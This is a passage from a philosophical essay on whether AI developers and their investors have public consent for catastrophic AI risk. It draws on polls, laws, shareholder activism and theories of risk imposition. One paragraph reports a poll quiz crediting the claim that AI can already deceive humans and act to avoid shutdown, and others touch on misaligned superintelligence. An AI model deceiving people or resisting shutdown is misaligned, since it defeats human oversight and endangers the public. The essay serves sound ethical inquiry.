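Katz concludes that because the contribution may be tiny, it usually won't be enough to make a purchase wrong once everything else is taken into account. With AI, though, the possible harm is so large that even a tiny part of it may not be negligible. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the whole offering raised the chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people by a tenth of a percentage point, which is 10,000 deaths on average. In proportion to the $830 she paid, the investor's part is about one eleven-thousandth of a death. At $10 million per life, that is roughly $900, slightly more than she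 paid.

The $900 is her share of what the buyers did together. Her staying out would have a far smaller effect, because someone else would have bought the shares. If the company lost only 1 percent of the money that cautious investors withheld, the effect would be about $9. The $9 is the relevant figure for an investor who cares only about consequences, and the $900 for one who cares about what she takes part in. Neither figure means much if the estimate of a tenth of a percentage point is wrong, and even its sign might be wrong.

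### Funding a more careful developer

The most serious defence of these investors is that their money could lower the total risk. People at Anthropic have argued that rivals would build dangerous AI anyway and would be less careful. This defence is stronger than the previous one because, if it is right, there is no wrongdoing for investors to share. Someone who pays for a careful driver to replace a drunk one hasn't endangered pedestrians, even though the careful driver could still hit one.

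Investors' money may lower the risk of catastrophe by helping the careful company lead the field, but it may also raise the risk by making every company hurry. Whether the reply succeeds depends on which effect is larger. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent if the careful company leads and 10 percent if a rival does, and the money raises the careful company's chance of leading from 40 to 60 percent. The overall risk then falls from 8.4 to 7.6 percent. But if the money also makes every company hurry, and hurrying adds one percentage point whoever leads, the overall risk rises to 8.6 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good ones. An investor who relies on this defence is therefore risking other people's lives on the basis of her own estimate of how rivals will react.

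She is also betting that the company will stay careful. *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026) reported concerns that shareholder pressure would strain the company's commitments. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which can help to justify pushing ahead (Axios' *Scoop*). If he is right, people inside the company may overrate how much worse its rivals would be, and investors who believe them will make the same mistake.

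Investors in any AI developer can tell themselves that theirs is the responsible one, but they can't all be right. An investor who uses this defence should therefore be able to say what makes her company safer than the others, and should be willing to sell or protest if that changes. If she would have bought the shares anyway, she can't claim safety as her reason.

### Pressing for caution from the inside

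Investors can also say that someone has to own the shares, and that it is better if the owners push for safety. The philosopher Avery Kolers defends a view of this kind. He thinks investment is so widespread in modern economies that people can hardly avoid taking part in immoral business unless they give up the standard forms of investing altogether. He argues that they need not always withdraw, because in some circumstances shareholder activism with moral aims is a valuable way of taking part in a deeply flawed system.

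Kolers is more forgiving than Langtry, who lets people buy into a misbehaving company only if they can stop the misbehaviour. (Langtry does tell small investors to ask whether enough other shareholders would join them.) But Kolers's position excuses only investors who engage in activism, not those who merely could, and it is more convincing if their activism has some chance of success.

In October 2026, before Anthropic's offering, New York City Comptroller Mark Levine, who oversees the city's pension funds, urged the company to pause its IPO plans until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. The city had less than $10 million invested in Anthropic, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*, so his influence came from his office and from what the pension funds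 might buy later. Anthropic contacted him within days (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO*, 2026).

SOC Investment Group, which campaigns on how companies treat workers and choose their boards, also urged caution about the offering. In November, officials from five Democratic-led states asked Anthropic how it reconciled its warnings of catastrophe with going public, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026). Anthropic went ahead with the offering that same week.

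At other companies, shareholders have put forward proposals about AI or pressed managers directly. Most of these efforts concern harms much smaller than a catastrophe. Walmart's investors rejected a proposal about AI's effect on workers' well-being (Reuters' *Walmart investors reject AI workplace report*, 2026). A coalition of investors managing $1.15 trillion pressed Alphabet, Google's parent company, to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services, and Norway's sovereign wealth fund backed the effort (Nolan's *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, 2026). Even these investors asked only for an explanation, which falls short of making a company stop.

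Shareholder proposals of all kinds won average support of 27.9 percent in 2026, the highest level in recent years, although shareholders submitted fewer of them (Randall, 2026, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*). At Anthropic, where the founders have 50.1 percent of the vote, a proposal with that much support among ordinary shareholders would get about 14 percent of the total if the founders opposed it. It would lose even if every ordinary shareholder voted for it, so no outside investor can meet Langtry's test of being able to prevent wrongdoing. A proposal could still embarrass the directors, or they could learn something new about their investors from it.

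Shareholders may soon lose the main way of making such proposals. The SEC's Rule 14a-8 requires US companies to put qualifying shareholder proposals to a vote at the company's expense, and the SEC has proposed to abolish it. State legislatures would then have to decide what rights shareholders have, for the first time in 80 years. Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment* reports that investor advocates fear a "race to the bottom". *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026) sets out the case for Congress to oppose the change. The National Legal and Policy Center has filed proposals asking Procter & Gamble, Microsoft and Oracle to keep accepting shareholder proposals, and Microsoft settled (Mr. CorpGov, 2026, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*). An investor who bought Anthropic shares to press for caution may have no formal way to do so.

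Giving up shares can attract more attention than voting them. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before any of their shares vest, or become theirs to keep. Coxon left after four, so he had no Anthropic shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. His announcement had more than 115 million views, and it was hard to dismiss as a way to raise the price of his own shares in the company. He still held shares in OpenAI, so on Langtry's view OpenAI's board was still acting on his behalf.

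Sandberg (2011) argued that even individual investors might change companies through a radically self-sacrificial campaign that wins the attention of powerful outsiders. Coxon was an employee, not an investor, but his resignation fits this description. The offering still went ahead two months later, but his resignation brought the question of who had agreed to the danger to far more people than a shareholder proposal would have reached.

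If shareholders did gain real influence over a developer's safety decisions, that would raise a new problem. *Economic and Political Objections to "Moral Capitalism"* (a 2025 paper in *Social Philosophy and Policy*) warns that major shareholders can use companies to settle social questions on their own, bypassing democratic procedures. A fund manager who persuaded Anthropic to delay a model would be deciding for the public as much as one who persuaded it to release it sooner, although the delay would usually be easier to reverse.

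*Engaging Ethically*, a paper on shareholder activism, says that activists have to decide whether they are prepared to give up some of their power so that the people affected can take part. An investor who wanted to act for people outside the company could ask it to give those people a say in what risks it takes, instead of only asking it to adopt the precautions she prefers. She might then have to accept a decision that lowered the value of her shares.

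## Whether the public has agreed in some other way

People often consent without saying so, which philosophers call tacit consent. For example, a customer who orders a meal in a restaurant agrees to pay for it, even if nobody mentions money. A frontier AI developer could argue that the public has tacitly accepted the risk of a catastrophe by using AI, benefiting from it, or electing governments that allow it.

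### Using a chatbot

More than a billion people use AI. The best case for treating this as consent is that they use it despite years of public warnings, some from the companies themselves, and that their subscriptions help pay for the next model. People who regularly choose to use a product can't easily claim that they want it shut down.

But people can want a product without accepting every danger involved in making it. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Americans most commonly use chatbots to search for information and to do their jobs. Someone who asks a chatbot to compare dishwashers accepts that the answer may be wrong, and perhaps that the company will store the question. Hardly anyone would say that this person has also agreed to have their life put at risk.

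AI use has also grown while opinions of it have worsened. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of US adults who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51 percent in April 2025 to 38 percent that November, while daily use rose from 14 to 21 percent. Polls by Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54 percent in April 2025 to 64 percent in March 2026. People sometimes choose things they dislike, and these trends make it hard to infer approval from use.

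Some users have little choice, since an employer can require its staff to use AI. Even if users' consent were valid, it would not cover anyone else. If two billion people used AI, three-quarters of the world's population would still have done nothing that could count as agreeing.

### Tacit consent and the option of leaving

The English philosopher John Locke gave the classic account of tacit consent in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He argued that people who had never sworn allegiance to a government still had to obey its laws, because anyone who enjoys any part of its territory tacitly consents to do so. This applied to people who owned land there, lodged there for a week or merely travelled on the highway. A developer could make a similar argument about everyone who enjoys an economy that increasingly relies on AI.

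David Hume replied to this kind of argument in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He argued that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages can't freely choose to leave his country, so staying doesn't show that he consents to its government. Hume compared him to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep and stays on board because he would drown if he jumped, not because he accepts the captain's authority.

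The public has even less choice about AI risk than Hume's peasant had about staying in his country. The peasant could emigrate if he had some money and learned a language, but nobody can escape a global catastrophe by moving.

Silence can count as consent under certain conditions, which the political philosopher A. John Simmons set out in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). In his example, a chairman tells the board that he is moving next week's meeting from Thursday to Tuesday and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody speaks, and their silence is consent because they know he is asking, they have time to answer, and objecting is easy and would do them little harm.

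No frontier AI developer has asked the public a question like the chairman's. Even if one had, people's use of chatbots would be a poor guide to their answers. Cancelling a subscription in protest doesn't reduce a customer's danger, so keeping it is no evidence that she accepts that danger.

In 2016 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, told *The New Yorker* that the company was working on a plan to let people across much of the world vote for members of a governance board. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* argues that this never happened, and complains that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic ever asked people whether they wanted chatbots. The complaint goes too far, because companies don't normally need the public's permission to sell something people can ignore. It is much stronger when applied to a danger people can't avoid.

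### Benefits as payment in advance

In *The Ethical and Political Basis of the Efficiency Norm* (1980), the legal scholar Richard Posner argued that people can consent to a loss by gaining beforehand from the practice that causes it. In his first example, someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses has consented to the loss, provided that nobody cheated or forced her. She knew that the chance of winning came with a chance of losing.

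Posner extended this idea to people who never bought anything like a ticket. A shopkeeper may lose customers to a better competitor, but the expected profits of running a shop already reflect that risk. He also applied the argument to accident law. Suppose a rule that makes only careless drivers pay for accidents is cheaper to run than one that makes drivers pay even when they were careful. Suppose it therefore saves each driver $100 a year in insurance. A driver injured in an accident that was nobody's fault gets nothing from the other driver. On Posner's view she has consented to this, because the savings compensated her in advance.

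The same reasoning could apply to AI. People already get translations, medical information and cheap software from it, and they may get cures for diseases. If a catastrophe follows, a developer could say that the public lost a gamble that was in its favour when the company took it.

This works only if the gamble was in each person's favour. At $10 million per life, the figure in the earlier examples, a 1 percent chance of death is a loss of $100,000, and few people have gained that much from AI. A farmer who has never used it has gained almost nothing but could die in a global catastrophe like anyone else. If the chance were one in a million, the loss would be only $10, and even the farmer might have gained more than that. Posner also measured gains and losses by what people are willing to pay, so the same risk counts as a smaller loss when it falls on the poor, who have less to spend on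 avoiding it.

In *Why Efficiency?*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1980) objected that having an interest in something is not the same as consenting to it. Ben would wrong Ana by taking her laptop without asking, even if he left twice its value on her desk.

Posner's own example supports Dworkin. Lotteries pay out less than they take in, so most tickets are bad value, but the losers are still bound because they consented by buying them. The farmer hasn't bought anything, and so hasn't consented in this way.

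Posner recognised that nobody had expressly agreed in cases like the car accident. He called the consent implied, and compared it to how judges fill a gap in a contract with the terms the parties would probably have chosen. But those parties had already agreed to a contract, whereas the farmer and the AI developer have no contract with each other. It also doesn't help to say that reasonable people would have accepted the gamble if asked, because someone who would have consented has not actually waived a claim.

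In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined that your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns to spend a day entertaining the street. You have enjoyed listening, and now it is your turn. Nozick thought you don't have to give up a day, because people can't give you something you didn't ask for and then demand something in return. If he is right, benefits that people never requested can hardly commit them to risking their lives.

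### What governments have decided

The mathematician Olle Häggström and others have called for democratic consent to this kind of risk. An elected legislature is the obvious body to give it, since its decisions can bind citizens who disagree with them. If Congress had heard the evidence on frontier AI and voted to allow it at a stated level of risk, it could reasonably claim to have accepted that risk on Americans' behalf.

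The main laws on frontier AI don't contain a decision of this kind. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Neither law limits catastrophic risk or requires developers to get permission before training a model.

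New York came closer to setting a limit in June 2025, when its legislature passed a version of the bill that barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that rule.

The European Union has gone further. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). But under the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act, developers write their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. The Commission can challenge a developer's choice, but European voters and their representatives haven't chosen an acceptable level of risk.

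A vote to make companies report on catastrophic risks is weak evidence that lawmakers accepted a chance of human extinction. This is true even of California's SB 53, the best evidence for a developer who could argue that these legislatures knew about the danger and in effect allowed it by regulating the industry instead of banning it. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so lawmakers plainly had disasters in mind when they let development continue.

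Congress has passed no comparable law, and President Trump told foreign leaders in November 2026 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. His policy is poor evidence that the public accepts the risk, although an elected president is entitled to make unpopular decisions. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 67 percent of US adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

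Even a clear vote in Congress might not count as public consent. Locke thought that governments get their authority from consent, but also that nobody has arbitrary power over their own life, so nobody can give a legislature that power. This limit can't rule out every deadly risk, because then governments couldn't build roads. But it is much harder to reconcile with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, the low end of Amodei's estimate.

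### What voters decided in November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections and will take control in January 2027. AI was a newly prominent issue, but candidates talked about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It added that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and the industry's did poorly.

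These results may not reveal what voters think about AI. Each voter had to choose between candidates with positions on taxes, health care and much else, and Ortutay and Sanders reported that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI. Someone who voted Democrat because of her medical bills has not expressed a view on superintelligence. If the results do reveal anything about AI, it is that voters want more regulation. The new Congress could hold the vote that previous Congresses never held, although Trump could veto what it passes.

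### People whom no legislature represents

The United States and the European Union together have just under a tenth of the world's population, and their legislatures have no authority to accept a risk for everyone else.

International law has dealt with a smaller version of this problem. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged farms across the border in Washington state. An arbitration tribunal held in 1941 that no state has the right to permit a use of its territory that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. By the same reasoning, permission from Congress wouldn't give an AI developer the right to injure people in Kenya. The precedent is limited, because the tribunal required clear evidence of injury and a frontier AI developer may so far have imposed only a risk. Kenya's government could accept that risk for its citizens, perhaps in a treaty,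 but nobody has asked it to.

Nearly three in ten people are under 18 and can't vote where the usual voting age applies. Legislators decide many things for children, but like parents, they are supposed to decide for the children's benefit. That makes it harder to justify a risk to children by pointing to what adults will gain.

Future people can't vote either, though they can usually repeal laws that their ancestors got wrong. Part of a legislature's authority comes from this chance to correct its mistakes at the next election or in the next generation. A decision that led to extinction would leave nobody to correct it.

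### What people tell pollsters

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can do it safely and controllably and there is "strong public buy-in". The institute complained when it presented the statement that companies were proceeding without broad public consent. The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Because these people chose to sign, the count is little evidence of what everyone else thinks.

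The institute also published a poll. For Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm questioned 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read that "superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and they rated possible benefits and dangers. The firm then divided them by how they thought such AI should be developed:

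- **Not bought in (64 percent).** They thought that companies should never develop it (30 percent), or should do so only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe.
- **Bought in (16 percent).** They would let companies develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.
- **Ambiguous (16 percent).** Their views fell between the other two.

Supporters of the status quo are a small minority, but how small depends on how the status quo is described. The institute's summary described it as "fast, unregulated development" and put support at 5 percent, according to a comment on the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025). This lower figure seems to leave out people who would rely on normal business processes, though relying on those processes is arguably a fairer description of the status quo.

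Bryson Gillette also tested how much respondents knew about what AI can already do.

| View of superhuman AI | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Not bought in** | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| **Ambiguous** | 13% | 16% | 20% |
| **Bought in** | 13% | 15% | 23% |

The pattern partly reflects how the test was scored. People got points for knowing that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid a shutdown, so those who recognised its dangers scored higher. The pattern is therefore limited evidence that better-informed people are less willing to accept the risk, which would matter because valid consent requires adequate information. Self-rated expertise points the other way, since respondents who called themselves advanced or expert were more common among the people who were bought in.

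Some answers were also inconsistent. Among people who work in AI, 52 percent supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both. A developer could not rely on such answers as informed consent, and its critics should be careful about treating them as firm refusals.

More recent polls have mostly asked about the speed of AI's progress. In February 2026, 63 percent of US adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent thought the pace was about right and 2 percent thought it was too slow, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The Associated Press and NORC got similar results in October, with 64 percent saying "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". In late May, YouGov (2026) found that majorities of Democrats,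 Republicans and independents thought AI was advancing too quickly.

Jacob Coxon's resignation came between the February and October polls. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) suggested that the reaction might have been partly an availability cascade, in which a belief spreads because people keep hearing it. Such a cascade can make agreement look wider than it is. But most Americans already thought in February that AI was moving too fast, so the September publicity can't explain that view.

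People can say AI is moving "too fast" without thinking it is too dangerous to accept. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his biggest worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he could answer "too fast" just as someone who fears extinction could. In the October poll, about 8 in 10 adults also called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, which is more relevant to catastrophe.

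Many people also want AI's benefits. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 67 percent thought solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66 percent thought the risk of extinction was a good reason not to. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported a September 2026 poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 registered voters chose careful development over rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries like China, according to Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*. The typical American seems willing to have more powerful AI on conditions that developers haven't yet met.

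Even a very favourable poll would not give a developer the public's consent. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving at the right speed is giving an opinion, not releasing Anthropic from a duty, and 2,000 respondents can't waive anyone else's claims. An unfavourable poll matters more because it weakens the argument from tacit consent. It is hard to interpret people's conduct as acceptance when most of them tell pollsters that they want something else. But these polls cover only the US, so they give no evidence of what most of the people at risk think.

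### Citizens' assemblies

A poll records what people think after a minute or two. A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen at random, as for a jury, who hear from experts and talk for several days before making recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended in 2017 that the country change its constitution to allow abortion. The assembly had no power to make the change. Parliament called a referendum, and 66 percent of voters approved the change in 2018.

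Assemblies and similar exercises on AI have tended to ask narrower questions than whether to accept a catastrophic risk. In 2024, for example, Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen residents over three weekends to discuss the EU's approach to AI in general. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic then trained a model on the results (*Collective Constitutional AI*). Anthropic didn't ask the participants whether it should build more powerful models.

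An assembly on that question could hear the competing estimates of the risk, question the developers and say what evidence of safety it would want. It could also include people whom Congress doesn't represent. If organisers chose 1,000 members in proportion to the world's population, about 180 would come from India and about 40 from the United States. Anthropic and OpenAI would have no legal duty to follow the assembly's recommendations, so governments would still have to act on them.

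## Whether imposing a risk requires consent

A frontier AI developer could concede that the public never agreed to the danger but argue that it doesn't need the public's agreement. People endanger strangers every day without asking. Drivers may hit pedestrians, pilots may crash into houses, and crane operators may drop loads into the street. If they do nothing wrong as long as they are careful, perhaps a careful AI developer does nothing wrong either.

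A rule that every risk needs consent would also be unworkable. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) points out that any resident could then stop you from driving through their town, and you could stop them from heating their house with coal because the smoke might damage your lungs. He calls the result "a society of stalemates". The problem is worse for a global risk, because an AI developer would face about 8,200 vetoes if only one person in a million refused.

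Still, some risks are wrong to impose. If someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger and the gun doesn't fire, the stranger is unharmed, but almost everyone would condemn the act. A theory of risk has to explain why this is wrong but driving past the stranger's house, which also imposes a small risk, is acceptable.

### Nozick on paying for risks

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick pictured a person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without permission. He asked why a society shouldn't let people cross it without permission if they pay the victim full compensation, enough to leave the victim no worse off.

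Part of his answer was that people would live in fear even if they were promised compensation. Someone who hears that a neighbour broke an arm and collected $2,000 might think the neighbour was lucky. But if a stranger said, "I may break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do," the same person would spend the month jumping at noises. People who were never attacked would be afraid too, and nobody would compensate them for it. Some injuries may also be impossible to compensate, so a rule that allowed them only if compensation was paid would in effect prohibit them.

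Nozick didn't want to prohibit every crossing without consent either. Sometimes nobody can know in advance who the victims will be, or finding and asking them would cost more than the act is worth. For a risky act, he saw three possible rules:

1. Prohibit the act, and punish it even if it harms nobody.
2. Allow the act if the person who does it compensates anyone it harms.
3. Allow the act if the person who does it pays everyone who bears the risk, whether or not it harms them.

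Nozick thought the third rule was fairer than a system without payments, but working out and paying billions of tiny sums would be enormously expensive. The legal philosopher Charles Fried had suggested a cheaper arrangement, in which people may impose normal risks of death on one another without paying. Nozick noted that this is unfair to a child who dies in a traffic accident before ever driving.

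He never found a principled way to separate risks that violate rights from risks that don't. His tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so it gives no obvious basis for treating any probability of harm as too small to count.

Neither form of payment works well for frontier AI, because no company could pay all the victims of a large disaster, or pay everyone in advance for more than a tiny risk of one. Fried's arrangement doesn't fit either. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, so a farmer in Kenya who accepts the risk from Anthropic gets no comparable freedom in return.

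That leaves prohibition, unless the risk is tiny. Nozick thought people sometimes owe compensation to those whose risky acts they forbid. If an epileptic may not drive, the people who are safer as a result should help pay for taxis. But Nozick, though best known for wanting a minimal state, thought residents owe nothing to a manufacturer whom they stop from using an unusually dangerous process, because the manufacturer still has other profitable options. A government that made AI companies stop training more powerful models could likewise argue that it owes their shareholders nothing, since the companies could still sell the models they have.

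### Thomson on a right against risk

In *The Realm of Rights*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) argued that people have a claim against others harming them, even by accident. She was much less sure that they have a claim against merely being put at risk.

In her example, a man clearing his land throws a log into the highway. Someone who walks to work that way every morning sees it in time and isn't hurt. The man acted wrongly, but it is hard to say whose claim he infringed. If everyone who might have tripped had a claim, so would a resident who was in Hong Kong that day, since he could have changed his plans and flown home.

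Limiting the claim to high risks doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to decide what counts as high. There was also no single risk from the log to measure, because the walker might have bruised a knee or broken his neck, and each injury had its own probability.

Thomson concluded that imposing a risk can be wrong without infringing anyone's claim. Russian roulette is wrong because it creates a high risk of death without a good enough reason. If she is right, the earlier argument that investors can't waive other people's claims loses its second premise, that everyone an AI company endangers has a claim against the danger. That doesn't help the company much, since it still needs a good enough reason to impose the risk.

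She added that the log-thrower's act was wrong largely because it was illegal. One log creates little danger, but the road would be much more dangerous if everyone could dump debris in it. Frontier AI may be similar. Even if no single training run adds much risk, letting every company train whatever it likes might add a great deal, which would be a reason to regulate all of them.

In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, Martin Smith (2024) argues that playing Russian roulette on a sleeping person seems very much to violate that person's rights. A bystander could use force to stop it, and no amount of pleasure for the player could justify it. But Smith also shows that it is hard to define the right by a probability. Suppose the player picks at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. The chance of death is 1 in 600,000, but the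 game is still outrageous. Making toast also carries some tiny risk of a fire that kills a neighbour, yet nobody objects to it.

A threshold can also encourage people to spread a danger more widely. In an example Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, a landowner can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, where it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming one neighbour, or in a river, where it has a one in a million chance of harming each of a million people. If the right covers only the larger individual risk, the river seems the better choice, even though the chance of harming at least one person there is about 63 percent.

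McCarthy's solution is that every risk infringes a right, but a sufficiently good reason can justify the infringement. Smith objects that this makes rights very easy to override, since wanting toast would be reason enough. In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Holm (2016) considers both thresholds and a duty to compensate for every infringement. Holm finds practical problems with each and concludes that a right against risk seems bound to fail unless someone can explain where the threshold lies.

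Most of these puzzles concern tiny risks. A 1 percent chance of death is 6,000 times the risk in the game with 100,000 revolvers, so a company that imposed it on everyone would exceed any plausible threshold. Spreading the danger over everyone doesn't make each person's risk smaller either, because in an extinction each person's chance of dying equals the chance of the catastrophe.

Smith proposes separating how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. If a toaster kills a neighbour, something has gone badly wrong and needs a special explanation, but a player who draws the loaded revolver has just been unlucky. This distinction could matter for AI even if the probability of catastrophe is low. If developers understood their systems as well as engineers understand toasters, a loss of control would be abnormal. But according to Hubinger, Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.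 If it built one anyway and the system turned out to be misaligned, the misalignment would not be abnormal.

### Hansson on fair exchanges of risk

Hansson begins with a right not to face risks from other people's actions and asks what can override it. He rejects the usual test in risk analysis, that total benefits must exceed total risks, because it lets one person's profit outweigh another person's danger. A polluting factory might benefit Sweden as a whole while the people living near it bear all the health risks and get little of the money.

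Requiring each risk to benefit everyone exposed to it would be too strict. A pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's car journey, but she may gain from a system in which everyone can drive. People can also exchange different risks. You may live near a factory whose product you never use, while someone far away lives near a factory that makes something you do use.

Even a system that benefits everyone can be unjust. Hansson imagines a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while the other class lives in safety and comfort. He therefore requires, for each person who bears the risk, "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

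Frontier AI does badly on reciprocity, since the Kenyan farmer doesn't endanger Anthropic's founders in return. A developer could answer that she belongs to a much larger exchange, in which she accepts the risks of AI and other people accept the risks of making her fertiliser and medicines. Modern technology as a whole has probably lengthened her life. But that reasoning could excuse almost any new danger by grouping it with beneficial technologies such as vaccines. Hansson calls his rule preliminary and doesn't explain where one system ends and another begins. A fairer test would compare her prospects with and without frontier AI while keeping the rest of modern technology the same.

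On that test, a developer could improve its case by spreading the gains, for example by offering cheap medical AI in poor countries or giving the public a share of its profits. How much this would help depends on the size of the risk. Free medical advice might be worth a one in a million chance of death, but hardly a 10 percent chance.

The farmer also can't opt out, whereas a villager who is afraid of cars can at least stay away from busy roads.

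Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, or roughly one person in 7,000. A technology that was harmless in most years but had a 1 in 7,000 chance each year of killing everyone would cause the same number of deaths on average. In one way it would be fairer, because it wouldn't sacrifice a few people for everyone else's convenience. But road deaths leave survivors who can sue, invent seat belts or vote to lower the speed limit. Nobody could learn from an extinction, and it would also prevent every later generation from existing. Hansson makes a related argument that when decisions are based on averages, good and bad luck tend to cancel out over many small risks, but good luck elsewhere can't make up for a nuclear war.

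### What each person could reasonably reject

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argued for contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Scanlon uses the idea of agreement to work out what people owe one another. He doesn't treat an imaginary agreement as if people had really waived their claims. Each person's objection counts separately, so small benefits to a million people don't add up to outweigh one person's death.

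Contractualists disagree about whether to judge people's objections to a risk before or after the outcome is known. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a permanent limp. The other gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying. Every child has good reason beforehand to prefer the second vaccine, but about 1,000 of them will die, and their complaint will be much more serious than a complaint about a limp.

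Judging a risk before its outcome is known, or *ex ante*, explains why people may fly planes and construct buildings. But *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that it often can't explain why society owes the victims compensation. If the risk was in their interest when others imposed it, they seem to have no complaint when it harms them. Judging the risk afterwards, or *ex post*, takes the victims more seriously, but it seems to prohibit many valuable activities. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) accepts this problem but argues that the *ex post* view is still tenable.

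The *ex ante* view could favour an AI developer if the risk is fairly low. A healthy 20-year-old who expects to live another 60 years would lose 1.2 years on average from a 2 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. A 70-year-old with a fatal disease would gain 1.5 years on average, less a little for his own share of the risk, if faster AI development gave him a 10 percent chance of a cure that added 15 years to his life. His objection to slowing down would then be slightly stronger than hers to going ahead. If the chance of catastrophe were 10 percent, she would lose six years on average, and her objection would be far stronger than his.

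Extinction is an awkward case for the *ex post* view. Frick's second vaccine will almost certainly have victims, whereas an AI catastrophe may never happen. Nobody can complain of having been killed unless it does, in which case everyone has died and nobody is left to enjoy the benefits. If a contractualist discounts the victims' complaint by the chance that there will be any victims, a 1 percent chance of killing everyone counts for much less than the certain death of 82 million people, which is hard to accept when the expected death toll is the same.

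### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Olle Häggström (2025) asks readers to imagine riding in a taxi with their two closest relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would say no.

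Häggström compares the taxi driver's choice to Sam Altman's decision about whether to release GPT-5. OpenAI released it the day after the date on the paper. Häggström concedes that GPT-5 could do far more good than saving five minutes. But the risk was to eight billion people rather than four, nobody had a reliable estimate of it, and the taxi driver at least asked his passengers. Häggström therefore thinks Altman had an even stronger duty to hold back than the driver did.

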